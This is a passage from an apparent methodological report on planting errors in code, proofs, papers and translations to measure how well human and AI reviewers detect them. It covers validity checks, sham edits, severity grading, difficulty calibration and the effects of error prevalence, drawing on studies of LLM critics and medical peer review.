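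A proof written entirely in Lean avoids the translation problem, but someone still has to run it to check that the planted error is real. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors planted in Lean proofs, includes a supposedly flawed proof that n + 0 = n. According to a note in the proof, the command `linarith` cannot complete the last step. But `linarith` proves linear equations and inequalities, such as n + 0 = n, so it should probably succeed, which would make the proof long-winded but correct.

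Researchers usually need experts to check factual claims in specialist subjects. Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians answer each of 319 medical exam questions. For 97 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the official key, so the researchers excluded those questions from their main results. In another of their datasets, two reviewers read model-written arguments about surgery. At least one reviewer objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598, and the researchers labeled the other 479 ambiguous. If the same expert plants and confirms an error, a second expert might not agree that it is one.

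### Checking errors in scientific papers

Xi and colleagues asked people to check some of the errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had planted in research papers. These reviewers judged 53 of 59 errors by Gemini (90%) and 57 of 59 by GPT-5 (97%) to be valid. The invalid edits restated an assumption, reframed a simplification, or pointed out a limitation already implicit in the paper.

The models' own validity check rejected only about half a percent of each model's errors. The human check is more convincing, but its sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of Gemini's errors that are invalid is wide, from about 5% to 20%.

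A high validity rate can also hide disagreement among the checkers. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, had a language model damage the reasoning in papers, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim. Three researchers checked a sample, and 90.2% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness according to their combined judgments. But their agreement on this question was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some edits were ambiguous, such as adding the word "significant", which readers may or may not take as a statistical claim.

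### Why filtering makes invalid errors more common

As the previous section showed, filtering for subtle errors also raises the share of changes that are not errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidates, of which 50 (5%) are not errors. If the filter keeps all 50 and 20% of the 950 real errors (190), then 50 of the 240 remaining items (21%) are not errors.

Even a perfect rater would now score only 79%. If experts find 80% of the real errors that remain and novices find 40%, their measured detection rates will be about 63% and 32%. Both groups look worse than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to about 32.

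Researchers can limit the damage by checking validity again after filtering. In this example, people would have to read 240 items instead of 1,000. Item response theory uses statistical models to estimate item difficulty and rater ability together. It can help researchers find suspicious items, such as those that skilled raters miss as often as unskilled ones.

The same effect may partly explain why people found more invalid errors in the paper benchmark than the models had, since the models checked validity before the difficulty filters were applied. The models may also have been too lenient, and the published figures cannot separate the two explanations.

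### Errors that were already there

The original work may already contain an error. A critic that reports only that error gets no credit, just as readers got none for finding unplanned flaws in the misleading summaries. A study that counts false alarms may also penalize the critic.

Researchers start from work that is likely to be sound, such as programs that pass their tests, solutions by experts and peer-reviewed papers. Any of these can still contain errors, as Recchia and colleagues found with their expert solutions.

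Dycke and Gurevych reduced the problem of flaws already in a paper by comparing reviews of its original and altered versions. Those flaws can influence both reviews, so most of their effect should cancel out. This works well for software, which can review both versions without remembering the first. People would remember, so a study would need different raters for each version. The comparison also shows only that the review changed, not whether the reviewer identified the planted flaw.

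To measure that, researchers have to match each reported problem to the record of the planted error. Xi and colleagues did this for scientific papers in two ways. The first compares the words of the passage that a model reported with those of a passage in the record:

similarity = 1 − word edits / words in the longer passage

Here "word edits" means the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one passage into the other. Suppose the record contains "Each bid adds 0.1 to the score of that pair", which has ten words, and a model reports "Each bid adds 0.1 to the score". Three insertions make them identical, so the similarity is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Anything above 0.5 counts as a match. The software also tries shorter runs of sentences, so that a correct quotation still matches even if the model included a neighbouring sentence.

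In the other method, a language model judges whether the two passages come from the same place. Xi and colleagues counted an error as found if either method reported a match. In the paper about colluding reviewers, for example, the sixth passage that Grok 4 listed contained the altered scoring formula. The judge wrongly rejected the match, but the word similarity was 0.62, so the error counted as found.

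To test this automatic scoring, two people independently judged whether models had found the planted error in 285 cases. They disagreed on 32, for a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On the other 253 cases, the automatic scoring matched their verdict 246 times, for an alpha of 0.93. This second alpha leaves out the cases on which the people disagreed, which were probably the hardest, so it does not show that the software was more reliable than the people.

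In a pilot with 190 cases, only 68% of the automatic matches were correct, compared with 91% in the main check. GPT-5 found 39% of the errors according to the automatic scoring. The true figure would be about 36% if its matches were as accurate as those in the main check, and about 30% with the error rates from the pilot.

Neither method takes into account why the model objected to a passage. The contractors who judged critiques for McAleese and colleagues did consider the reason, which takes more labour but is closer to what a detection rate should measure.

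### Edits that leave traces

An edit may also leave clues that have little to do with the error. If the path function has a comment saying "resolve symbolic links" and the contractor changes the line below it from `realpath` to `abspath`, the comment no longer matches the code, which may lead a rater to check that line more closely. In an essay, a new sentence might be more formal than those around it. Natural errors can cause mismatches too, but a model that misunderstands a task will often write comments that fit its misunderstanding.

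An edit can leave traces that automatic checks miss. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, studied software that predicts whether a conference will accept a paper. In one test, they deleted the paragraphs that reported a particular result. One of the researchers later read 20 deletions that had passed the automatic checks and judged six invalid. All six had left traces, such as a connecting word with nothing to connect to, a wrong count of experiments or an empty heading.

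Models sometimes explain the errors they plant. *CriticLean* (2025), which works with mathematical statements in Lean, uses a prompt that instructs the model to plant flaws without adding comments about its changes. The examples printed in *FormalRewardBench* include comments that begin with "ERROR". These help readers of the paper, but researchers would have to delete them before testing anyone.

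Even if an edit leaves no trace, a checker familiar with the original can detect a changed formula without working out why the new one is wrong. Partly for this reason, Xi and colleagues used only papers first posted after January 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran to March 2025 and may have included some of the originals, but the model had one of the lower scores.

McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish tampered code from untampered code, to check whether planting bugs left other traces. Even a small classifier should learn to spot an obvious mark, such as unusual formatting. The small classifiers struggled, which suggests there was no such mark. Larger ones did better, but this could be because they recognized the bugs themselves.

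The researchers also looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of them. Critics relying only on the same clues as the classifier should have failed in most of these cases, so they evidently used other evidence too. Comparing this detection rate with the rate in the other 90% of cases would show whether the classifier's clues helped them at all.

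### Sham edits

A more direct test is to make sham edits, which change the wording but leave the content correct. In the path function, a researcher might rename `safe_dir` to `allowed_dir` throughout. If raters become suspicious of that version too, they are reacting to signs of editing rather than to an error.

Clean controls can't show whether raters are reacting to the editing itself, because nobody has edited them. Suppose raters object to 10% of clean controls, 25% of outputs with sham edits, which add no error, and 60% of outputs with planted errors. Editing alone then accounts for 15 percentage points, and the errors account for another 35. With only clean controls, researchers would attribute all 50 points to the errors.

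Dycke and Gurevych included a similar comparison. Besides the 391 versions with damaged reasoning, they made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British instead of American spelling or passive instead of active sentences. They also added some minor language mistakes, which should not affect a paper's soundness. The amount of changed text was similar in both groups. None of the 12 automatic review systems they tested reacted significantly differently to the two kinds of edit. Their reviews often changed even after harmless edits, so without this comparison, some changes that followed the damaging edits could have looked like responses to flawed reasoning.

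To make sure that their measures could detect a difference, the researchers also simulated a reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score. The simulated reviewer did react differently to the two kinds of edit. However, the finding applies only to ordinary reviews by systems from 2025 or earlier. The researchers did not ask the systems to search for errors, and doing so might have produced better results.

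The harmless edits were also not perfectly matched to the harmful ones, because GPT-4o-mini planted the flaws while Phi-4 made most of the harmless changes. If the review systems had reacted differently to the two groups, the models' writing styles might have been the cause. Using the same model for both kinds of edit, in the same kinds of passages, would rule this out.

Researchers have to check sham edits as carefully as planted errors, since a careless rewording can change the meaning. When Yang and Wang asked a model to reword whole papers without changing their content, all 28 attempts failed the checks. Some dropped a cautious phrase, and others presented a planned result as a finished one. When the model reworded single paragraphs instead, about 70% passed the automatic checks, and all 20 that one of the researchers read were valid.

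Deletions are harder to match with a sham edit. To make a sham for a deleted result, Yang and Wang deleted a similar amount of background text. But reviewers may reasonably mark a paper down for leaving out earlier work, so this sham may itself make the paper worse.

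## How is the severity of a planted error graded?

A detection rate counts every error equally, so a rater who misses ten misspellings gets the same score as one who misses ten security holes. Researchers therefore grade each error's severity (the harm it would do if nobody noticed it) separately from its subtlety.

### Raters with equal detection rates

Suppose a researcher plants 12 minor, 6 major and 2 critical errors, and three raters find ten errors each. All three have a detection rate of 50%. To take severity into account, she can give each grade a weight and calculate

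weighted detection rate = total weight of the errors found / total weight of the errors planted

The table uses weights of 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one, and either 25 or 10 for a critical one.

| Rater | Minor found | Major found | Critical found | Weighted rate (critical = 25) | Weighted rate (critical = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0 | 15% | 23% |
| B | 4 | 6 | 0 | 37% | 55% |
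| C | 8 | 0 | 2 | 63% | 45% |

Rater A found mostly trivial slips and comes last with either set of weights. Whether B or C is better depends on how much worse a critical error is than a major one. The researcher has to judge that from what the errors would do in practice, because the raters' answers don't show it. Large weights also make the result depend on very few errors. With a weight of 25, missing one of the two critical errors lowers a rater's score by 27 percentage points. If the researcher also reports the detection rate for each grade, readers can apply their own weights.

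Researchers need to grade severity separately from subtlety. A severe error may be easier to find because it conflicts with more of the surrounding text, but a tamperer may also hide it more carefully. If researchers classed the errors that most raters miss as the most severe, they couldn't test whether raters miss severe errors more often.

### Ways to assign a grade

The most direct method is to ask an expert to grade each error using written definitions. Experts can take the context into account, but they are expensive and may disagree with each other.

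A consequence test checks whether the answer, the conclusion or the program's behaviour differs between the original and the altered version. Someone still has to decide which changes matter. In the path function from the earlier sections, the `startswith` comparison gives the right result for almost every path. A count of failed tests would therefore make the bug look mild, even though an attacker would use the few paths where it fails.

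Researchers can also give a whole category of errors the same grade or penalty in advance, for example by rating every wrong number as critical. This is quick and consistent, but a wrong number in a drug dose does more harm than one in the age of a building.

Finally, a language model can read an error in context and apply the definitions. This makes it possible to grade thousands of errors, provided someone has checked the model's grades.

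How researchers plant errors also affects their severity. Xi and colleagues aimed their errors at a paper's main claims, and the bugs that contractors inserted for McAleese and colleagues were more severe than naturally occurring ones.

### Major and minor errors in manuscripts

Researchers studying medical peer review graded planted errors by severity long before anyone tested language models this way. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious report of a migraine treatment trial, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. They classed an error as major if it was irreparable and either invalidated or greatly weakened the study's conclusions.

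The journal received 203 reviews. On average, reviewers found about 34% of the major errors and 23% of the minor ones. Those who recommended rejection found 39% and 25%, while the few who recommended acceptance found 17% and 12%. About two thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, an error they are unlikely to have ignored as trivial.

Reviewers may have noticed some minor errors without reporting them, because a reviewer who has found a flaw serious enough to reject the paper has little reason to list small ones. The lower detection rate for minor errors therefore does not show that they were harder to see.

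In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn published an experiment at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They introduced eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who responded commented on an average of two, and 16% commented on none. This average counts all eight weaknesses equally, so it does not show whether reviewers caught the worst ones.

A larger experiment at the *BMJ* did separate major errors from minor ones. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues altered three reports of medical trials so that each contained nine major and five minor errors. They studied 607 reviewers, some of whom received training between papers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on the failings of peer review. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major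 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% each time. Training made only a slight difference.

A grade of "major" is a poor measure of how subtle an error is, because major errors were not equally easy to find. Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, meaning that the trial did not assign patients to treatments by chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Since reviewers found only about 30% of the major errors overall, they must have caught some of the others much less often.

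### Graded errors in translations

Translation researchers use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) to categorize errors and grade them as minor, major or critical. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) loosely followed this scheme when they planted errors in English translations from ten languages. They made 31,000 examples, each with one controlled change, to test programs that score translations automatically.

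| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Readers can easily recover the meaning | The last word appears twice |
| Major | Some details are missing | "Church" becomes "building" |
| Critical | Crucial information is missing, or the reader cannot tell that information is wrong | "Relieve the pain" becomes "relieve the pleasure" |

Most of these programs, called metrics, compare a translation with one written by a person. Karpinska and colleagues first measured how often each of 14 metrics gave the altered translation a lower score than the original. The table shows the results for four. BLEU counts overlapping words and phrases, and the others use trained language models. COMET-QE uses only the source sentence and the translation.

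| Metric | Critical | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 80.3% | 83.4% | 72.5% |
| BERTScore | 98.1% | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| COMET | 96.2% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| COMET-QE | 84.5% | 76.7% | 89.9% |

BERTScore and COMET did well on every grade, but this test asks only whether the score fell. A metric that took off one point for a repeated word and one point for a reversed meaning would get full marks. To find out whether larger errors led to larger drops, Karpinska and colleagues calculated a ratio for each type of error:

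sensitivity = drop in score caused by the error / drop caused by deleting the whole translation

The metrics' sensitivity to an error often did not match its severity grade. BERTScore had a sensitivity of 0.044 to a wrong number, which is a critical error, and 0.33 to lowercasing the whole sentence, which is a minor one. Lowercasing probably has a larger effect because it can alter several words at once, whereas a wrong year alters only one. COMET-QE was less sensitive to a negated sentence (0.16) than to two neighbouring words in the wrong order (0.41), even though its developers had trained it on people's MQM ratings.

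Some of the disorder may come from the grades, because Karpinska and colleagues gave most types of error a single grade. One error they graded as critical changes the founding date of a Chinese consulate from 1979 to 1997, which few readers would call catastrophic. But coarse grades can't explain why lower-case letters should generally matter more than wrong numbers.

A later study, *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023), shows why results by grade are useful. It tested metrics on the same errors and found that adding information about individual words helped with every grade except critical, where an improvement would have mattered most.

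### Seven faults in a data science project

The marks graders give can also show how seriously they take an error. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, planted seven faults in copies of one good project, one fault per copy. The project, a short paper and its code, analyzed data from the US Geological Survey (USGS). Seven language models graded every copy three times, using a 26-item, 108-point rubric. The marks below are percentages.

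| Planted fault | Average of seven graders | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 82 | 92 |
| Random numbers presented as USGS data | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjustment for latitude missing from the model but claimed in the paper | 90 | 77 | 77 |
| Wrong main result in the headline | 92 | 82 | 87 |
| Tests that check nothing | 92 | 80 | 88 |
| Wrong source named for the data | 93 | 83 | 90 |
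| Causal claim for a model that shows only an association | 93 | 85 | 86 |
| Broken reference to a table | 95 | 84 | 93 |

Only the fabricated data clearly lowered the average mark. Six of the seven graders gave the copy with fabricated data zero, and the seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave every copy 100%. The rubric required a zero for any project that used generated data in the main paper, so the six zeros are not independent judgments of severity.

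Misstating the main result lowered the mark by only 3 points on average. When the same model graded the same finished project three times, its marks differed from one another by almost 4 points on average. The 3-point drop may still be real, because an average over 21 gradings varies less than a single mark, but it is very small for an error that misinforms everyone who reads only the headline.

When the score drops only a little, the grader may have missed the fault, detected it but treated it as minor, or been prevented by the rubric from taking off more. The rubric has 26 items, so a fault that affects one or two of them can't lower the score much, even if it is serious. GPT-6 Sol took off 15 points for the missing adjustment, so it probably did detect that one. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to check whether the graders' comments mention the fault. Alexander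 also used just one project, and the same faults might matter more or less in others.

### Language models as judges of severity

A judge that assesses one error at a time avoids the problem of small deductions in a long rubric. Nie, Ye and colleagues built such a judge for mathematical proofs in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). They wanted it to reject as many wrong proofs as possible before experts had to read them, while rejecting hardly any correct ones. One language model searches a proof for possible errors, and another, the validator, assesses each suggestion.

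The validator first checks whether the proof contains the alleged error. If not, it labels the error "not real". If the error exists, the validator decides whether it is a good enough reason to reject the proof. An error is "minor" if, for example, the proof never uses the mistaken claim, and "substantial" if the only complete line of argument depends on that claim.

The researchers ran the validator repeatedly on each suggestion and used the share of "substantial" verdicts as a score. On research-level proofs, a substantial error outscored one that was minor or not real about 90% of the time, with ties counting half. A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, supplied the labels, so the result measures agreement between two models rather than with experts. The score reflects how consistently the validator labels an error substantial, not how severe the error is. An obvious but barely substantial error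 could therefore score higher than a much more serious one that the validator confirms less consistently.

Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, used a finer scale. They were developing a detector of AI-written mathematics and wanted to know whether it was simply reacting to mistakes, so they needed a model that could tell sound proofs from flawed ones. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol by having it grade the worst problem in each proof from 0 to 10, according to how much work a repair would take:

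| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No defect found after a genuine search |
| 1–2 | Cosmetic problem that a referee would not mention |
| 3–4 | Real gap that a careful reader can close in one line |
| 5–6 | Hole that needs a substantial new argument, though the claim is probably true |
| 7–8 | The proof does not establish the claim, and it is unclear how to repair it |
| 9–10 | The claim itself is false |

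The judge must write the missing line if it calls a gap a one-line repair, and it must give or sketch a counterexample if it calls the claim false. It grades only the worst problem so that a long list of trivial complaints can't add up to a high score.

Huang and colleagues tried this on 17 proofs that each contained a natural error pointed out by conference reviewers, and on 13 that reviewers had described as correct. The flawed proofs had a mean score of 7.08 and the others 4.23. Twelve of the 17 flawed proofs scored 5 or more, compared with 2 of the other 13.

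The judge can evidently distinguish the groups, but not reliably enough to grade a single proof. Five flawed proofs scored below 5, either because the judge missed the flaw or because the reviewers had overrated it. The controls, which reviewers considered correct, also scored higher than one might expect, perhaps partly because the prompt told the judge that every published proof has imperfections and that scores of 1 to 4 are normal. Without the controls, a reader might take a score of 4 as evidence of a serious problem.

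The experiment did not test whether an error that scores 8 is worse than one that scores 6, because the proofs had no human severity grades for comparison. With planted errors, experts could grade the severity in advance, and researchers could check whether the problem the judge scored was the planted one.

### A false step with a true conclusion

Graders disagree most about errors that break an argument but leave its conclusion true. For example, the earlier proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 was altered to claim that any number divisible by a and by b is divisible by ab, without requiring that a and b have no common factor.

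Nie and colleagues gave their validator a different policy for each collection of proofs. Two of those policies, a test of the conclusion and the 0-to-10 scale would probably grade the error as follows:

| Standard | Probable grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion change? | No harm | n³ − n is still divisible by 6 |
| Policy for Putnam competition problems | Substantial | The proof relies on a false mathematical claim |
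| Policy for research-level proofs | Minor | A reader can correct the claim without changing the main argument |
| Scale from 0 to 10 | 3 or 4 | Restoring the condition takes one line |

Each of these grades is right for a different use of the proof. The error doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but a student who learns the false rule may conclude that every number divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 24. Nie and colleagues similarly point out that an error that is acceptable in a proof sketch can cause a serious accident in production.

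Some false steps are harder to repair. Nie and colleagues examined a solution about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. One step in the solution is that every cut must run all the way across the large rectangle. A square divided into one wide strip at the top and two smaller squares side by side below it is a counterexample. The later steps depend on this false one, so correcting it would mean finding a new argument. The dataset's original annotators had labeled the solution valid, but Nie and colleagues relabeled it invalid. A test that checked only whether the conclusion was true could not distinguish this error from the dropped condition.

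The same difficulty arises with published research. Nie and colleagues used their system to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in all of them, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. None of the mistakes was severe if judged only by its effect on those conclusions, but readers who relied on a faulty intermediate result could have carried the error into their own work.

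An error can make a conclusion false or leave it without a proof, and researchers can record these two harms separately. Huang and colleagues' judge, for example, gives a severity score and also classifies the claim as true as stated, true after rewording, probably true but unproven, or false. With both grades, a study can show whether a rater misses one kind of error or both.

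## How hard should planted errors be to tell raters apart?

Researchers who want to compare raters learn most from errors that the raters catch about half the time. With errors that nearly everyone catches or nearly everyone misses, telling novices from experts takes hundreds of extra judgments.

Suppose that, for any given error, an expert's odds of catching it (the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it) are 2.7 times a novice's. With errors of middling difficulty, novices might catch 38% and experts 62%. With easy errors, the same difference in skill might show up as 95% and 98%. A standard formula gives the number of judgments needed from each group:

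n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, and 7.85 is the value for a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of revealing the difference.

| Novices catch | Experts catch | Judgments needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | about 570 |
| 38% | 62% | about 62 |
| 62% | 82% | about 80 |
| 82% | 92% | about 150 |
| 95% | 98% | about 570 |

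These figures use unrounded detection rates. If each review takes fifty minutes, as was typical for OpenAI's contractors, 62 judgments per group take about 100 hours across both groups, and 570 per group take 950 hours.

The errors don't have to be exactly in the middle of the scale, since moving from the second row to the third adds only 18 judgments per group. The rate at which medical reviewers found major errors in a paper, about 30%, is also well within the useful range. But if raters only accept or reject an output, they can be right half the time by guessing, so the middle of the scale is 75% rather than 50%.

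The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, as they would be if 62 raters each judged a different error. In practice each rater usually judges several errors, and a careful rater tends to do well on all of them. Suppose each rater judges ten errors, and two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula used earlier for bugs from the same tamperer, each group then needs 62 × (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 174 judgments. That takes 18 raters per group, compared with seven if the judgments were independent.

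Judgments of the same error are related too. If every rater looks for the same bug, the researcher learns only which group is better at finding that bug, and the other group might be better at finding a different one. Giving both groups the same varied set of errors helps, because an unusually hard error then lowers both groups' detection rates.

### Calibrating a set of errors

Nobody can reliably tell how hard an error is by looking at it, so researchers have to try the errors out. They can do this in six steps:

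1. Write more errors than the study needs, over a wide range of difficulty. If the writers have misjudged the difficulty, some of the errors will still be usable.
2. Pilot the errors, mixed with clean controls, on raters like those in the study. Students are a poor substitute for professional programmers, and a language model is a poor substitute for either.
3. Drop or revise the errors that almost everyone or almost no one finds. If no one found an error, first check that it is valid. Small revisions can be enough. In the path function, for example, deleting a comment that says "resolve symbolic links" makes the missing `realpath` harder to notice.
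4. Fix the time limit and the tools that raters may use. If most of the errors are too hard to find in ten minutes, allowing twenty may be easier than rewriting them.
5. Keep a few very easy errors as attention checks and a few very hard ones as headroom. A rater who misses a glaring error may not be reading, and the hard errors leave room for raters who are better than anyone in the pilot.
6. Measure the detection rates again on fresh raters, under the final conditions.

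The last step is needed because a small pilot exaggerates differences between errors. Suppose ten raters look for 100 errors, each with a true detection rate of 50%. By chance alone, about five errors will get two or fewer detections, and another five or so will get eight or more. If a researcher keeps the five least-detected errors as her hard ones, new raters will catch about half of them.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models handle 30 languages, used several of these steps. For a translation test, the researchers wrote 100 English sentences, including six simple ones to check that the software was working. Four strong models scored so close together that the researchers also made a harder subset from the 50 sentences on which those models did worst on average. This widened the range of the four scores from 0.18 to 0.26 points on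 a five-point scale. Like other filters, this selection probably puts those four models at a slight disadvantage.

### Choosing the next error for each rater

A fixed set of errors can't be moderately difficult for everyone. If novices catch half of them, experts may catch nearly all. In an adaptive test, the next error depends on how the rater has done so far.

The simplest adaptive tests are staircase methods, which psychologists use to find, for example, the faintest sound a person can hear. The researcher sorts the errors into difficulty levels, and software moves the rater up one level after a catch and down one after a miss. A programmer who starts at level 5 might catch errors at levels 5, 6 and 7, miss one at level 8, catch one at level 7, and miss another at level 8. She has settled between levels 7 and 8, where she catches about half the errors.

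In a common variation, the rater moves up only after two catches in a row but still moves down after a single miss. The rater then settles at the level where the chance of two catches in a row is 50%. If p is the chance of catching any one error there, p² = 0.5, so p is about 71%.

Every rater ends up with roughly the same detection rate, so the rate no longer measures skill. The researcher instead compares the difficulty levels at which raters settle, which makes sense only if the levels are in the right order and carefully calibrated.

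Staircases are worth using when judgments are quick, raters vary widely in skill, and the researcher has a large stock of calibrated errors. Checking short factual answers could meet these conditions. With fifty-minute code reviews, a rater might spend a whole day reaching the right difficulty level. Someone also has to decide immediately whether the rater has identified the planted error, because that determines which error to show next. Language models can usually read the entire set, so there is less reason to use a staircase with them.

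### A ceiling and a floor

Planted errors can't tell raters apart if every rater catches them, as happened in a small test of proof checking. In *MathCoPilot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in proofs of two theorems about numerical methods for solving differential equations. One proof applied an equation that holds only for piecewise polynomial functions to a function that isn't piecewise polynomial. The other applied a result about linear quantities to a quantity that isn't linear. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 rejected both proofs and identified the decisive mistakes.

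The test therefore doesn't show which model is better at checking proofs. The models did differ at writing formal proofs of the same theorems, with GPT-5.4 succeeding in four of six attempts and Gemini in two. The test also doesn't establish that the models are good at catching errors, because each was given only two flawed proofs, and a model that catches half of such errors would catch both a quarter of the time.

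Burkert and colleagues' grammar test has the opposite problem, because it is too hard for most models. Professional linguists wrote sentences in each language, half of them with a grammatical error, and a sentence qualified only if at least two models on a panel of five misjudged it. The researchers then chose 100 per language from the sentences that other linguists approved, mainly those that had misled the most models. Three of the five models misjudged "Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen" (Finnish for "We were supposed to go to Thailand"), a sentence left out of the final test. Its last word has the wrong ending and should be "Thaimaahan".

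The researchers scored models with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect judgments and 0 for guessing. Of 53 models, 29 scored zero or below even in their best configuration, and the highest score was 0.36. On a sample of ordinary errors written by linguists and not selected for difficulty, the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. Their low scores on the main test therefore came from the selection of difficult sentences rather than a general inability to recognize bad grammar.

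The hard sentences were still useful for comparing the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 on them and GPT-5.5 scored 0.18, compared with 0.94 and 0.90 on ordinary errors. Low scores are harder to interpret. The lowest was −0.34, much worse than guessing. Burkert and colleagues attribute such scores to blind spots that a model shares with the panel, so a low rank partly reflects making the same mistakes as the panel.

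### Telling raters what to expect

The same error can be easy to detect in one study and hard in another because detection also depends on the conditions of the review. One of the simplest ways to make errors easier to detect is to tell raters what to look for. *Less is More* (Braz and Aeberhard, 2022) reports an experiment in which 150 people, most of them experienced developers, reviewed code that contained security vulnerabilities. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist did not help significantly, even when it was tailored to the vulnerabilities in the code.

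If "eight times as likely" refers to probability, at most one reviewer in eight found a vulnerability without the instruction. If it refers to odds, the detection rate could have risen from, say, 25% to 73%. Either way, one sentence in the instructions can make a hard error moderately difficult to find, or a moderately difficult one easy.

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which many reviewers who had missed a well-known vulnerability found it once they knew the code contained one. They evidently knew enough to recognize it, so their first result depended more on what they were looking for than on what they could understand.

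### How often errors occur

Raters also miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have studied this mostly with images, because airport screeners and radiologists look for targets that are almost never there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes the first experiment on the subject, in which people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The lower prevalence reduced detection from near the ceiling to 70%, which is much more informative for telling raters apart.

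*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. They therefore tended to miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. The shift in how much evidence they needed was larger when they learned after each image whether they had been right, and it did not differ significantly between novices and professionals. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, so the published average may be too high.

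Asking more people does not always solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew this, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Majority votes among seven students missed even more. A majority vote helps when most people are right, but here most individual judgments of cancerous cells were wrong, and the students all tended to err in the same direction.

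Reading a program is very different from looking at a picture, and none of these experiments used AI-written work, so the effect on code or proofs may be larger or smaller. If it is similar, a study in which half the outputs contain an error will overestimate how many errors the same raters would catch in ordinary work, where errors may be much rarer. Reproducing realistic conditions takes many more reviews: if only 1% of outputs contain a planted error, collecting 62 judgments of outputs with errors takes 6,200 reviews.

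The share of flawed outputs also affects comparisons between people and models. A model that receives each output in a separate prompt can't learn how common errors are, but a person who has just approved thirty sound programs may expect the next one to be sound too. People may therefore compare more favorably with a model in a study with many errors than they would in practice.

### Practice examples and attention checks

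Even the examples that researchers use to train or monitor raters can change the detection rate. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment in which people labeled images of cells, 20% of which were cancerous. The researchers mixed in other images on which people received feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when only 20% did. A practice session in which half of the programs have a bug could similarly lead raters to expect bugs.

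Airports use planted errors much as the radar stations that inspired Gerald Weinberg did. Their software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, mainly to train and monitor screeners. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained one. When the researchers added 50 displays that contained a T and came with feedback to a block of 250 ordinary displays, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no false alarms.

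When the students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the added displays. Similarly, if attention checks are all misspellings, raters may start looking for misspellings, which won't help them notice that a function follows symbolic links. Researchers can reduce this risk by varying the checks and giving no feedback on them.

### Time, tools and length

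More time lets raters trace a calculation or reread a passage, but it may not help those who lack the necessary knowledge. Researchers can measure the effect of time by giving similar raters the same errors under different time limits. Comparing separate studies with different time limits doesn't isolate this effect, because their outputs and raters differ too.

A language model's nearest equivalent to time is how much it reasons before answering. On the M-GATE grammar test, GPT-5.5's score rose from −0.07 without reasoning to 0.18 with the most reasoning. Most models improved, but Mistral Small 4's score fell by 0.28. A model's detection rate therefore has to be reported with its reasoning setting.

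Tools help more with some errors than with others. A rater with a search engine can quickly catch a false answer like "Labour Party", but searching is little help with the altered scoring formula in the paper about colluding reviewers. Giving raters a new tool can therefore change which errors are hardest to find, as well as how many raters find each error.

Errors are harder to find in longer outputs because raters have to divide their attention. The bug in the path function, for example, is easier to find in a three-line excerpt than in a two-thousand-line program. Length also affected the models that looked for altered lines in proofs. If researchers shorten their outputs after the pilot to save money, they have to measure the detection rates again.

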